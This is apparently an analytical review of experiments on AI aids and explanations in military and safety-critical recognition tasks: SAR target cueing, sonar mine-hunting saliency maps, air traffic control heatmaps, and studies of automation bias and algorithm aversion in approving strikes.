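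*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants identify aircraft in ten scenarios, and after each answer they see a right or wrong recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Because participants answer before they see any advice, researchers could add reference images to half of the recommendations and measure whether the images made people more likely to abandon a right answer.

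People who commit to an answer before seeing the aid's label also anchor less on the aid, because they have to look at the image first. But they may anchor on their own answer instead, and they take longer.

### Boxes on radar images

A much older US Air Force experiment found that an aid could raise confidence without improving accuracy. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes how 12 volunteers at an air base tried to find a Scud missile launcher in SAR images. None had used radar operationally, but nine had taken part in earlier experiments with SAR images. Every image also contained two other vehicles, one a MAN truck chosen because it resembled the launcher.

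Each volunteer saw the same 180 images twice, once plain and once with four boxes marking possible targets. They could point anywhere in the image and switch the boxes off. The boxes came from a detector that marks spots that stand out from their surroundings. The system also had a classification stage, but there weren't enough training images to use it, so the boxes had no labels or reasons.

People found the launcher in 79% of the images both with and without boxes, and took about the same time. With the boxes, their average confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 6. The rise was largest at the site with scattered pines and bushes, where confidence went from 3.1 to 3.8 while accuracy went from 63% to 62%.

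See and colleagues regard the higher confidence as a benefit because operators have to keep making decisions under difficult conditions. But people at that site were surer of their answers while still wrong on more than a third of the images. A commander relying on their stated certainty would have been worse informed with the boxes than without them.

The average also hides large differences between images. In a third of them, all four boxes were false alarms. In another third, the boxes marked the launcher and the MAN truck, and in the rest they marked all three vehicles. The table gives times for correct answers only.

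| Boxes | Open ground | Beside trees | Scattered trees | All sites | Seconds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Four false alarms | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| Launcher and MAN truck marked | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| All three vehicles marked | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% | 4.2 | 4.7 |

See and colleagues conclude that an aid whose cues are all false is worse than no aid. This may well be true, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The 79% in the first row covers all 180 images, while the 71% covers only the 60 in which the detector missed every vehicle. Vehicles the detector missed may also have been harder for people to see. On open ground, people found the launcher every time when all the boxes were false, compared with 95% of the time without boxes. False boxes are unlikely to have helped, so the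 groups of images probably differed in difficulty. A fair test would compare the same 60 images with and without their boxes.

The same problem affects the good result in the last row, which also has a simpler explanation than trust in a reliable aid. People were told to look for three bright returns close together, so three boxes in a cluster would have left them little searching to do.

When every box in an image was a false alarm, people still found the launcher 71% of the time by looking outside the boxes. Among the scattered trees, finding it took an average of 14.5 seconds, compared with 8.6 without boxes. Anchoring was evidently limited here, perhaps because a box in the wrong place is easier to dismiss than a wrong name on the right vehicle. People had also seen the detector fail in many other images, and a unit with a usually reliable aid would have less practice at ignoring it.

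Zelnio and Fendley's volunteers gained 17 points or more from their aids, a large contrast with the boxes. But one group had to name a vehicle and the other had to find one. The detector also missed the launcher in a third of the images and added three or four false alarms to every image. Labels seem to help when they're right often enough. In an infrared ship-recognition experiment by Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991), summarised by See and colleagues, suggested identities significantly improved accuracy when they were right 70% or 90% of the time, but not when they were right half the time.

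### One match or three

See and colleagues also describe a 1996 experiment by Entin, Entin and Serfaty that comes closer to testing example-based explanations. People searched for targets in simulated scenes of seven to ten black silhouettes, about half of which were targets. An aid drew a square around each suspected target. For any marked object, people could call up more information, which was the closest match, the closest match with a confidence rating, or the three closest matches in order.

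Both versions of the aid marked 90% of the real targets. The accurate version also marked 10% of the other objects, and the inaccurate version marked 40% of them. With equal numbers of targets and non-targets, an object marked by the accurate version is a real target 90% of the time, compared with 69% for the inaccurate version.

People did better with either version of the aid than without it. Those using the accurate aid did best when they saw three matches, but with the inaccurate aid, three matches gave the worst results of the three displays. One possible reason is that three similar-looking targets make a false alarm, such as a wrong "T-72" label, more convincing than one does.

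The hypothetical unit that moved to new terrain had the same problem. A developer who tested the three-match display with an accurate classifier would adopt it, but it would be the worst choice where the classifier made more mistakes. Most participants said they would prefer the single match with a confidence rating under high time pressure. In a follow-up by two of the same researchers, that display again made people more accurate, but their decisions took about 25% longer.

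The three matches in that experiment were the closest fits, in ranked order. In the T-72 example, showing the nearest T-72 and the nearest BMP-2 might be more useful, even if the three nearest cases are all T-72s. The analyst would then have to look for differences between the two vehicles, and a picture of the alternative makes it harder to look only for confirmation. Zelnio and Fendley's good result with two labels is consistent with this idea, but those labels came without pictures.

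### Missing tests on overhead images

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested prototypes or counterfactuals with people identifying targets in satellite, aerial or radar images. Work on explainable radar classifiers has concentrated on the models. For instance, *PAHD* (Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a SAR classifier meant to give commanding officers more detail than a label, and reports tests of it on the MSTAR dataset.

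The closest evidence from studies of people uses ordinary photographs. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) compares nearest-neighbour displays with explanations that mark which parts of two images match, using images of everyday objects and birds. It reports that human-AI teams were more accurate with the matched parts. Telling similar birds apart is a reasonable stand-in for telling armoured vehicles apart in a sharp photograph, but a poor one for doing so in a radar image, where a matched pair of bright dots means little to someone who can't tell which part of the vehicle reflected them.

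That experiment also combined people and software in a way that would reduce the time needed. The software classifies an image on its own when its confidence score is above a threshold, and people handle the rest. Suppose a vehicle classifier scores above the threshold on 70 of 100 images and is right on 95% of those, while analysts using reference images are right on 80% of the other 30. Overall accuracy would be 90.5%. At 8.7 seconds an image, the analysts would spend a little over four minutes on their 30 images. Analysts working unaided on all 100 would need more than eight minutes at Zelnio and Fendley's average speed.

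Sending analysts only the network's low-confidence classifications could work for sorting an archive, but it's much riskier for nominating targets. If the network labelled a civilian truck "BMP-2" with 97% confidence, the analyst would never see the truck or the reference images that might have exposed the mistake.

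## Saliency maps for sonar operators hunting mines

Navies search for mines by making sonar images of the seabed and deciding which objects in them are dangerous. In *AI Explainability and Acceptance*, Richard, Habonneau and colleagues (2024) tested whether saliency maps help operators make these decisions. The maps slowed the operators down and didn't improve their classifications, but half the operators saw some use in them.

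### What the operator looks at

Synthetic aperture sonar (SAS) works much like SAR, but with sound. As in a SAR image, a solid object usually appears as a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it.

An operator can work out the object's height from the length of its shadow. If the sonar is *H* metres above a flat seabed, the shadow is *L* metres long and its far end is *R* metres away along the seabed, the object's height is

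*h* = *H* · *L* / *R*

For example, if the sonar is 10 metres up and a shadow 2.5 metres long ends 50 metres away, the object is half a metre tall. It could be a mine, a boulder or an oil drum. Sand ripples also cast shadows, and a half-buried mine casts a shorter shadow than an exposed one.

ATR software for this task typically labels a small image of each object as a mine or something harmless. Researchers disagree about which kind of image to use. *On Object Detection and Explainability with Sonar Imagery* argues that people must be able to read the images for detection and explanations to work. It contrasts this with the view of Xie and colleagues, who released a set of raw sonar images because they think enhancing images for human viewers can remove information or introduce errors.

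### The operator tests

Richard and colleagues say that mine-warfare operators are still reluctant to accept automatic target recognition (ATR) because its decisions are hard to understand, even though it performs nearly as well as human experts. They had operators classify synthetic aperture sonar images unaided, with ATR, and with ATR plus a saliency map.

As in DARPA's framework, comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the explanation. In a 2022 review by Schemmer and colleagues covering many kinds of task, people with explained AI did better than people working alone, but no better than people with unexplained AI.

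The conference paper on the tests, *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, lists the operators' opinions, the time they took and two measures of accuracy:

probability of classification = mines labelled "mine" / all mines

probability of false alarm = harmless objects labelled "mine" / all harmless objects

Researchers need both because an operator can find more mines simply by saying "mine" more often. Suppose a survey finds 1,000 objects, of which 10 are mines. An operator with a classification probability of 80% and a false-alarm probability of 10% reports 8 of the mines and 99 harmless objects. With a saliency map, the same operator has probabilities of 90% and 20%, and reports 9 mines and 198 harmless objects. A common measure of how well someone tells two things apart is

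*d*′ = *z*(probability of classification) − *z*(probability of false alarm)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations. Here *d*′ is 2.12 both with and without the map. The map made the operator more willing to say "mine" but no better at recognising one. A navy might still want this, because one more mine found could be worth 99 extra inspections by divers or underwater robots, but it could get the same result by telling operators to be more cautious.

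In the real tests, the maps increased response time without improving the quality of classification. The abstracts of both papers report this without figures, so they don't show how long the delay was, how many operators took part or how experienced they were. If the group was small, the tests could easily have missed a modest improvement.

Five extra seconds for each of 1,000 objects would add almost an hour and a half to a survey. The maps would have to provide some benefit to justify that time, and the operators' favourable opinions are weak evidence that they do. The image searchers in Vasu and colleagues' study also liked saliency maps, but the maps slowed them down for a small and uncertain gain.

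A supporter of the maps could reply that their benefit is getting operators to accept the ATR system. If operators ignore a good system because they don't understand it, maps that lead them to use it could improve their results over months, even without improving them in a short test, provided the maps don't also increase overreliance.

### Choosing which map to show

Richard and colleagues implemented several post-hoc methods and compared their maps before testing with operators how useful they were. Their companion paper on the methods, *Explainable AI Methods for Underwater Mine Warfare* (2025), was motivated by the need to understand in detail how neural networks reach their decisions.

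*Can we trust this prediction?*, Van Looy's 2025 master's dissertation at Ghent University, shows one way to choose a saliency method. He trained two networks to separate mine-like objects from other objects in sonar images, one clearly more accurate than the other, and applied LIME, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM to 20 images. He compared the maps for agreement with one another, faithfulness (measured with insertion and deletion scores) and sparsity (how concentrated a map is).

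He measured sparsity with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If a map divides its importance equally among four patches, the coefficient is 0. If the shares are 10, 20, 30 and 40%, it is 0.25, and if one patch has everything, it is 0.75, the maximum for four patches. A concentrated map is quicker to read, but the coefficient doesn't measure whether the map highlights the right object.

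Grad-CAM and Score-CAM did better than LIME, and all three methods produced more faithful and more concentrated maps for the more accurate network. The second result suggests that maps are less reliable when a network is bad, which is when they are most needed to expose its flaws. But 20 images and two networks are too few to establish this, and no operators took part.

The method that scores best on such measures may not help people most. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, showed 166 people maps from LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation. The participants, graduates in information or communication technology, estimated how accurate an image classifier was and predicted which images it would get right. Trust and satisfaction were about the same for all three methods. Grad-CAM helped people most with the tasks, but Guided Backpropagation had the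 best mathematical scores.

Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network, so its good scores are a reason to distrust the scores. Kares and colleagues had predicted that it would do best with users because it highlights edges, which they believed human perception favours over surfaces. Some of the mathematical scores were related to how well people understood the classifier, but often in the opposite direction to the one expected. Every participant saw maps, so the experiment can rank the three methods but can't show that any of them is better than no map.

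### When people already look in the right place

The result in mine hunting may have occurred because the maps pointed to things the operators were already looking at. In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this explanation in a different task. They studied how well 68 young adults from a university could learn the behaviour of YOLOv5s, a widely used object detector, on road scene images.

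Participants first predicted which vehicles the detector would find and which other objects it would mistake for vehicles. They also saw detected vehicles, each with a small part covered by random noise, and judged whether the noise would change the detector's output. They then studied 32 pictures with coloured boxes marking the detector's correct detections, misses and false alarms. One group could also switch to a saliency map of each picture. Finally, everyone repeated the predictions on new pictures.

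| What participants had to predict | Change after studying the output | Extra benefit from maps |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's false alarms | Improved | None found |
| Which vehicles it would find or miss | No clear change | None found |
| Whether covering part of a vehicle matters | Improved | None found |
| Its overall performance | No closer to the truth | None found |

Qi and colleagues conclude that seeing the output was enough to produce the improvements. Practice may also have contributed, because both groups saw the output and did the same tasks twice. The comparison between the groups is more reliable, but with about 34 people in each, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the maps.

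The researchers also tracked participants' eyes, made maps of where they looked, and ran a deletion test on these maps. The human attention maps did about as well as the saliency maps, and the two kinds tended to do well on the same pictures. People were already looking at the parts that mattered to the detector, so a saliency map could add little.

A trained sonar operator presumably looks at the echo and the shadow without being told to. If the network relies on them too, its saliency map marks what the operator has already examined, and reading the map takes extra time. Researchers could check this by tracking operators' eye movements and running the same deletion test on a mine classifier.

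There is good reason to doubt that this explanation applies to mines. Richard and colleagues used classifiers, and Qi and colleagues think that classifiers, unlike detectors, may not use the same features as people. They cite an experiment in which saliency maps adjusted to resemble human attention became more faithful for detectors but less faithful for classifiers. A map of a mine classifier might therefore show the operator something new, such as the network's use of sand ripples.

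Earlier studies of image classifiers found some benefit from saliency maps. In a 2022 experiment by Yang and colleagues, people at first expected the AI to classify pictures as they would, and the maps helped them correct this belief and predict its answers. But the contrast with detectors is weaker than Qi and colleagues suggest. They cite *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) as another study in which maps improved predictions. That paper reports that the maps helped people learn some of the features the network was sensitive to, but gave "very limited help" in anticipating its output for new images.

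### Judging the object or judging the software

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps, for which sonar images were eligible. It distinguishes AI-focused tasks, in which people judge the software, for example by predicting its answer or looking for a bias, from image-focused tasks, in which they judge the picture with the software's help. Predicting a mine detector's mistakes is an AI-focused task, while deciding whether an object is a mine is image-focused. The maps improved performance in some studies, but in many they made no difference or made it worse.

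Explanations helped less often in image-focused tasks, which include mine hunting. When they did help, it was usually only when the AI was right, whereas in AI-focused tasks it was usually only when the AI was wrong. This difference may explain why Turek reported that explanations in DARPA's program helped more when the AI was wrong, while Mishra and colleagues found no such help for people pricing cars. The image-focused pattern is less useful to a mine hunter, because a map might make the operator more willing to accept a correct "mine" label without making it easier to reject a wrong one.

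The choice of saliency method had little effect across the studies in Müller's review. If that holds for sonar, switching methods is unlikely to make the maps useful. A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output, but not how the network interpreted them. If the shadow is highlighted, the operator still doesn't know whether the network treated it as the shadow of a cylinder or of a boulder. The length of the shadow would be more useful, because the operator could use it to calculate the object's height.

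In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues cite two experiments in which saliency maps did not help people classify pictures, whether the maps marked highly relevant areas or completely irrelevant ones. They point out that someone who can see the whole picture may not need a map to classify it. In their own experiments, they therefore hid everything except the areas that a person or a saliency method had selected, and measured how quickly and accurately people could name what each picture showed.

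The study used areas of pictures that other people had looked at, areas that people had marked by hand, and areas chosen by two saliency methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI. People could easily recognise indoor scenes and landscapes from the Grad-CAM areas, but not single objects. With the XRAI areas, they could easily recognise single objects, but not indoor scenes and landscapes. A neural network given the same cropped pictures mostly agreed with people about which areas chosen by the saliency methods were easy to classify, but not about which areas chosen by humans were.

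These results are a reason to be careful with Grad-CAM in mine hunting, because a mine on the seabed is a single object. However, the experiments used photographs, and a method that fails to isolate a lighthouse may do better with a bright echo on dark sand. The experiments also show that people may not be able to use the same areas of an image as a network, so asking mine hunters to mark the important areas wouldn't necessarily show whether a map is faithful.

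The maps may still be useful before the software reaches operators. Arhant (2024), in *Interpretable AI to identify biases and build trust with end users*, presents saliency maps and uncertainty estimates as ways to find biases in networks that divide synthetic aperture sonar (SAS) images into regions of seabed. Müller found benefits more often in AI-focused tasks like this one.

### A map that air traffic controllers could check

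Air traffic controllers had a better experience with a coloured map, by some measures. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested 11 experts, with 15 years of experience on average, and 10 students near the end of their training. Both groups had to keep aircraft apart using software that tries many routes and proposes the best one it finds.

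The plain display showed the proposed routes and the orders the controller would have to give. The explained display added green areas where an aircraft could safely change course and red areas where it would come within seven nautical miles of another. Cartocci and colleagues call this a heatmap. Unlike a saliency map on a sonar image, it shows what would happen on other routes, so a controller can check whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right.

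They estimated workload from electrical activity in the brain, recorded with sensors on the scalp:

workload = theta activity at the front of the head / alpha activity towards the back

Theta and alpha are slow brain rhythms. Theta tends to rise with mental effort and alpha tends to fall, so a higher theta-to-alpha ratio indicates a higher workload.

Controllers had a lower workload with the coloured map and were more willing to use the software. A second brain measure, meant to capture acceptance, also favoured the map, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The map made no clear difference to how much controllers thought the software would improve their work. Students were more positive than experts about the software with either display.

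The evidence for the two favourable results is weak. If the map had no effect, differences at least as large would appear about 3% of the time for workload and 5% for willingness to use. Researchers who test four measures at once often require this probability to be below about 1% for each, and neither result meets that standard. Each controller also completed only one measured scenario with each display. Cartocci and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

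The researchers measured brain activity and opinions, but didn't report whether the map led to better or faster decisions. The lower workload may therefore mean only that controllers checked the proposals less. In interviews, the experts preferred the plain display despite the brain readings. They worried that the coloured areas would clutter the screen and hide critical information. Participants generally thought the map would be more useful for training and planning than for controlling live traffic.

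## Explanations and soldiers' willingness to approve a strike

After a vehicle is recognised, someone still has to approve the strike, often based on a software recommendation. That person may rely too much on the advice, accepting it without checking it properly (automation bias), or too little, rejecting it because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion). In two experiments, Israeli military personnel were averse to an AI system's recommendations until they got more detail about the strikes. It's much less clear that the detail improved their decisions.

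Either habit can kill people. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The usual example of automation bias is Lavender, Israeli software that identified suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises reports in which an officer described spending about 20 seconds on each proposed target and adding only "a stamp of approval". Israel's military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that appearing in it doesn't make someone a lawful target. *What is Human in Judgment?* says the early reports of checks lasting only seconds are probably incorrect. Since it is disputed how officers used Lavender, experiments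 are one way to find out how people respond to such systems.

### The Israeli experiments

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers, Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky of the University of Haifa, built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes their plan to give participants intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts and see which source they deferred to more.

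*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study found no evidence of automation bias.

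In the paper's abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers describe the added detail as "explainable AI" features and say that it promoted more thoughtful evaluation of the software's recommendations. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of any effect, so the original gap between the two sources could have been two percentage points or twenty.

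A reader commenting under Schneier's post, citing the paper's page numbers, reports that both experiments compared AI with human analysts and that the scenarios in the second experiment also showed three points of source data. The reader adds that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, approval depended partly on factors unrelated to whether the target was the right one.

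### What two separate experiments can support

The strongest design would randomly assign people within one experiment to AI or human intelligence, and to a version with or without the extra detail. If *h* is the share of human-sourced strikes that people approve and *a* the share of AI-sourced ones, the effect of the detail on aversion is

(*h* − *a*, without detail) − (*h* − *a*, with detail)

Because chance alone decides who gets which version, nothing except the detail should cause a difference between the two gaps.

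If the detail appeared only in the second experiment, as the reader's comment suggests, each experiment can still show whether the source mattered under its own conditions. Comparing the two experiments gives weaker evidence, because they may have differed in other ways, such as who took part and when. A change that raised approval equally for both sources would cancel out of the formula, but newspaper reports of targeting software errors between the two surveys could change approval for only one source.

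To conclude that the detail removed the aversion, researchers also have to test the change in the approval gap between the two experiments, not just each gap separately. Suppose 2,000 people are split equally among the four groups, each person judges one strike, and about half of the strikes get approval. A 7-point gap in the first experiment would be convincing, since chance would produce one that large only about 3% of the time. A 3-point gap in the second could easily be chance, but so could the change from 7 points to 3. A large gap that shrank almost to zero would pass the test of the change much more easily.

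The kind of detail also matters. An intercepted call that places a commander in a building is evidence about the target and would be useful whoever passed it on. A saliency map only describes how the software treated an image of a vehicle and adds no evidence about the vehicle itself. Both fit a broad definition of an explanation, but people might reasonably respond to the call and ignore the map. If the three points of source data were like the call, the experiments support showing approvers the underlying intelligence much more than they support showing them saliency maps.

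### Why more approval may not be an improvement

One could argue that the detail helped soldiers make better decisions. On this argument, soldiers hold back from strikes because an AI recommended them, and detail lets them judge a strike on its content instead. They would then approve more of the software's recommendations, and their decisions would improve because the extra strikes are ones they should have approved.

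The experiments support the claim that soldiers held back because of the source, but their caution isn't necessarily a mistake. An approver can phone a human analyst to ask where a report came from or how sure the analyst is. If they can't question the software in the same way, they have good reason to be more careful, particularly when many civilians are nearby. Whether this caution is a bias, as the word "aversion" implies, depends on how reliable the two sources are.

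There is also some support for the researchers' claim that participants evaluated strikes more thoughtfully, judging them on their content. If people respond differently to AI and human intelligence when they know little, and alike when they know more, they are probably giving less weight to the source and more to the facts. That would be a better way to decide, even without a measure of the outcome. Participants also responded differently to high and low collateral damage, which they would not have done if they were approving every strike automatically. This evidence comes from military personnel using a realistic interface.

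It is less certain that people approved more AI-recommended strikes. The gap could have closed because approval of the AI's recommendations rose or because approval of human analysts' recommendations fell. For example, if approval without detail is 60% for human analysts and 50% for AI, both could be 60% with detail, or both could be 50%. Shereshevsky's statement that the gap disappeared is true either way, but the second outcome would mean that the detail made people more critical of human analysts' recommendations without raising approval of the AI's.

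The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the extra strikes were the right ones, because neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions any wrong recommendations or any measure of accuracy.

Suppose the software recommends 100 strikes, of which 10 are mistaken. Anonymous officers described an internal assessment that put Lavender's error rate at about that level, though nobody has independently audited it. Without detail, approvers accept 54 sound strikes and 6 mistaken ones. With detail, they accept 70 strikes instead of 60. Those 70 could include 68 sound strikes and 2 mistaken ones, which would be a great improvement, or 62 sound and 8 mistaken, which would mean the detail had led to two more mistaken attacks. A study that recorded only approvals would get the same result in both cases.

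Researchers can score the identification of a target as right or wrong, but they can't judge the approval of a strike from the facts alone. International humanitarian law prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and two careful officers who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether the expected harm is excessive. Researchers may therefore have to compare participants' decisions with those of a panel of legal advisers, who won't always agree.

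Shereshevsky's own theoretical work gives another reason to be wary of higher approval. He points out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and that armed forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find and attack every target. In his example, a human process might find 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 in a day. He worries that this will lead to far more destruction without anyone breaking the law. At 50 targets a day, raising approval from 50% to 60% would add five strikes every day. If soldiers' reluctance to act on software is one of the remaining limits on attacks, removing it does harm even when every target is lawful.

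The finding of no automation bias is relative to human analysts. The experiments could show whether people deferred more to the software than to a person, but not whether they deferred too much to both. If participants approved 90% of human recommendations and 80% of the software's, and a third of all the recommendations were wrong, they would count as averse to AI by this measure but still approve many bad strikes.

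The experiment could fairly easily include some scenarios with a flaw in the detail, such as a key phone intercept dated three weeks before the strike. People should then approve more of the sound strikes and fewer of the flawed ones if the detail makes them more thoughtful, but more of both if it only reassures them.

### Survey scenarios and operational pressure

One objection to the Israeli experiments is that nobody would die if a participant got an answer wrong. Participants also know that researchers are watching, and they have no queue of targets waiting or commander asking for more. Serhan (2024), in *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza May Be Setting a New Warfare*, reported that Israeli officers said they sometimes defer to programs that suggest bombing targets. If people who are sceptical of such programs in a survey still defer to them in war, the survey is a poor guide to how they will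 behave in combat.

This is a good reason not to assume that the results carry over, but it doesn't show which way they would change. A heavy workload may push people towards accepting the software's answer. Fear of killing civilians may push them towards rejecting it, and the crew of the Vincennes rejected a correct output under extreme pressure. Shereshevsky expects high stakes to make aversion to the software more likely, and notes that scholars who predict automation bias in targeting often do so without evidence. He also acknowledges that his work is a single study with clear limitations.

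Experience with a system is probably as important as pressure. A survey participant sees a few recommendations from unfamiliar software, while an officer may see thousands from the same system, most of them apparently fine. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Soldiers who are cautious about a new system could therefore come to trust it too much after a year of good results, and a survey that lasts a few minutes would miss this change.

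### West Point cadets and wrong advice

In the West Point experiment, recommendations were equally likely to be right or wrong. The results show how a group of future officers handled bad advice, but the experiment didn't test explanations because none of the recommendations came with one.

In May 2025, 236 cadets decided whether aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. They had 7 or 10 seconds to compare the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail with a guide. They then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

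The researchers measured automation bias and aversion only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all AI-advised rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
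| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all AI-advised rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

By either measure, cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that military education may be the reason but acknowledges that the experiment can't prove it.

A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. The public got 52% right in practice, about what they would have got by guessing between the two possible answers, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The difference remained after adjustment for practice accuracy, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The groups also took the survey three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time.

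The figures for aversion, which suggest that people rejected correct advice in almost half of all rounds, are probably far too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count even rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

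The number of rejections can be roughly corrected. Half of the 516 recommendations, or 258, should have been right, and the researchers counted 229 of these as rejected. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, about 199 of the 258 recommendations only confirmed the cadet's answer. The other 59 or so contradicted a wrong answer, and cadets switched in about 29 of those cases. That leaves around 30 real rejections, or 6% of all AI-advised rounds.

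The same assumption gives about 199 rounds in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer, and cadets switched to the wrong answer in 20 of them. So they accepted about half of the corrections they needed and about a tenth of the mistaken ones. These numbers depend on a guess about the cadets' first answers, but they suggest that cadets could tell good advice from bad fairly well, at least when they could check it against the picture. They were still too reluctant to change a wrong answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that this reluctance may reflect confidence in their own judgement more than distrust of the software.

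Two groups with almost the same average trust in AI followed wrong advice at very different rates. In the statistical model, attitudes to AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice either. A force that used a trust questionnaire to choose its operators, or to decide whether a new display was safe, could easily miss a difference this large.

An Australian Army paper, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, concerns software closer to target recognition. Vision AI detects and tracks objects on a screen and labels them with categories such as "vehicle" or "person". A soldier can't tell from the label "person" whether that person is a lawful target, and most of an ethical decision about an attack depends on information the label doesn't include. A soldier who gave the label little weight therefore wouldn't necessarily be showing algorithm aversion.

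### How trust can rise without cause

An explanation should make an approver more confident only if convincing explanations accompany right recommendations more often than wrong ones. The rule is

odds after = odds before × (share of right recommendations with a convincing explanation / share of wrong recommendations with one)

If software is right 80% of the time, the odds that a given recommendation is right are 4 to 1. If 90% of its right recommendations and only 30% of its wrong ones have convincing explanations, a convincing explanation raises those odds to 12 to 1, or 92%. If 85% of the wrong recommendations have convincing explanations too, the odds rise only to about 4.2 to 1, or 81%. An approver who becomes 92% confident anyway is 11 percentage points more confident than the evidence justifies. If the software can produce a convincing explanation for any target, its explanations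 shouldn't raise anyone's confidence.

Approvers rarely know these shares, so they tend to judge by how sensible an explanation looks. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed this with an image classifier in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy in Intelligent Systems*. Participants whose explanations made little sense to a person, unlike those given to others in the study, significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even after using it and seeing how it performed.

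In that experiment, poor explanations lowered people's estimates without cause. But a developer could also raise users' estimates, possibly too far, by replacing odd-looking explanations with sensible-looking ones without changing the classifier. Honest explanations would probably earn less trust, because a faithful saliency map looks strange when the classifier relies on grass. A user who distrusts that map may underestimate the classifier's accuracy on familiar terrain but be right to expect trouble elsewhere.

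Trust can rise even without an explanation. In the West Point experiment, the researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing. Both kinds were equally likely to be right, because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random. Cadets still switched their answers almost twice as often for the adviser described as well tested, in 8.5% of cases compared with 4.6%. (The paper's tables give higher switching rates than its text, so the ratio is more useful than the levels.) Members of the public treated the two kinds of adviser almost the same.

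*What is Human in Judgment?* treats the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. Outside an experiment, that would usually be right, since well-tested systems ought to be more accurate. But the cadets saw only a sentence, with no test results, and a contractor could write the same sentence about a system tested in the wrong terrain. An approver would be better off knowing how often the system had been wrong about similar targets in similar places.

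## Explanations under time pressure

Aids and saliency maps slowed people down in the vehicle and sonar experiments. The delay matters little when there is time to spare, but an operator with a deadline may have to choose between examining the image and reading the explanation. An operator can also skip both and accept the label.

### Sixty seconds to treat an alien

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to prescribe medicines for imaginary aliens. The screen showed each alien's symptoms and the rules for treating it. In one puzzle, the alien was thirsty, vomiting and bloated, with a migraine and brain fog. According to the rules, brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and an alien with low blood pressure, migraine, thirst and bloating needs tranquillisers. The AI recommended tranquillisers and gave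 low blood pressure as its reason. The explanation was always an intermediate symptom like this, so people could check it against the rules.

Vitamins also fitted the rules in that puzzle, but they covered fewer symptoms. Participants scored 1 point for the best medicine, 0.5 for a valid but inferior one and 0 for a wrong one. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so anyone who always followed it would have scored about 0.70 on average.

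The main experiment had 316 participants, recruited online, who each worked for 20 minutes. One group had no AI. A second saw the AI's recommendation and explanation with each puzzle, and a third saw them only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. A fourth got a random mixture of the three. About half the participants also saw two clocks, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds for each puzzle. The second clock turned red at zero but didn't cut anyone off. In the table, "bad advice" means a wrong or inferior recommendation.

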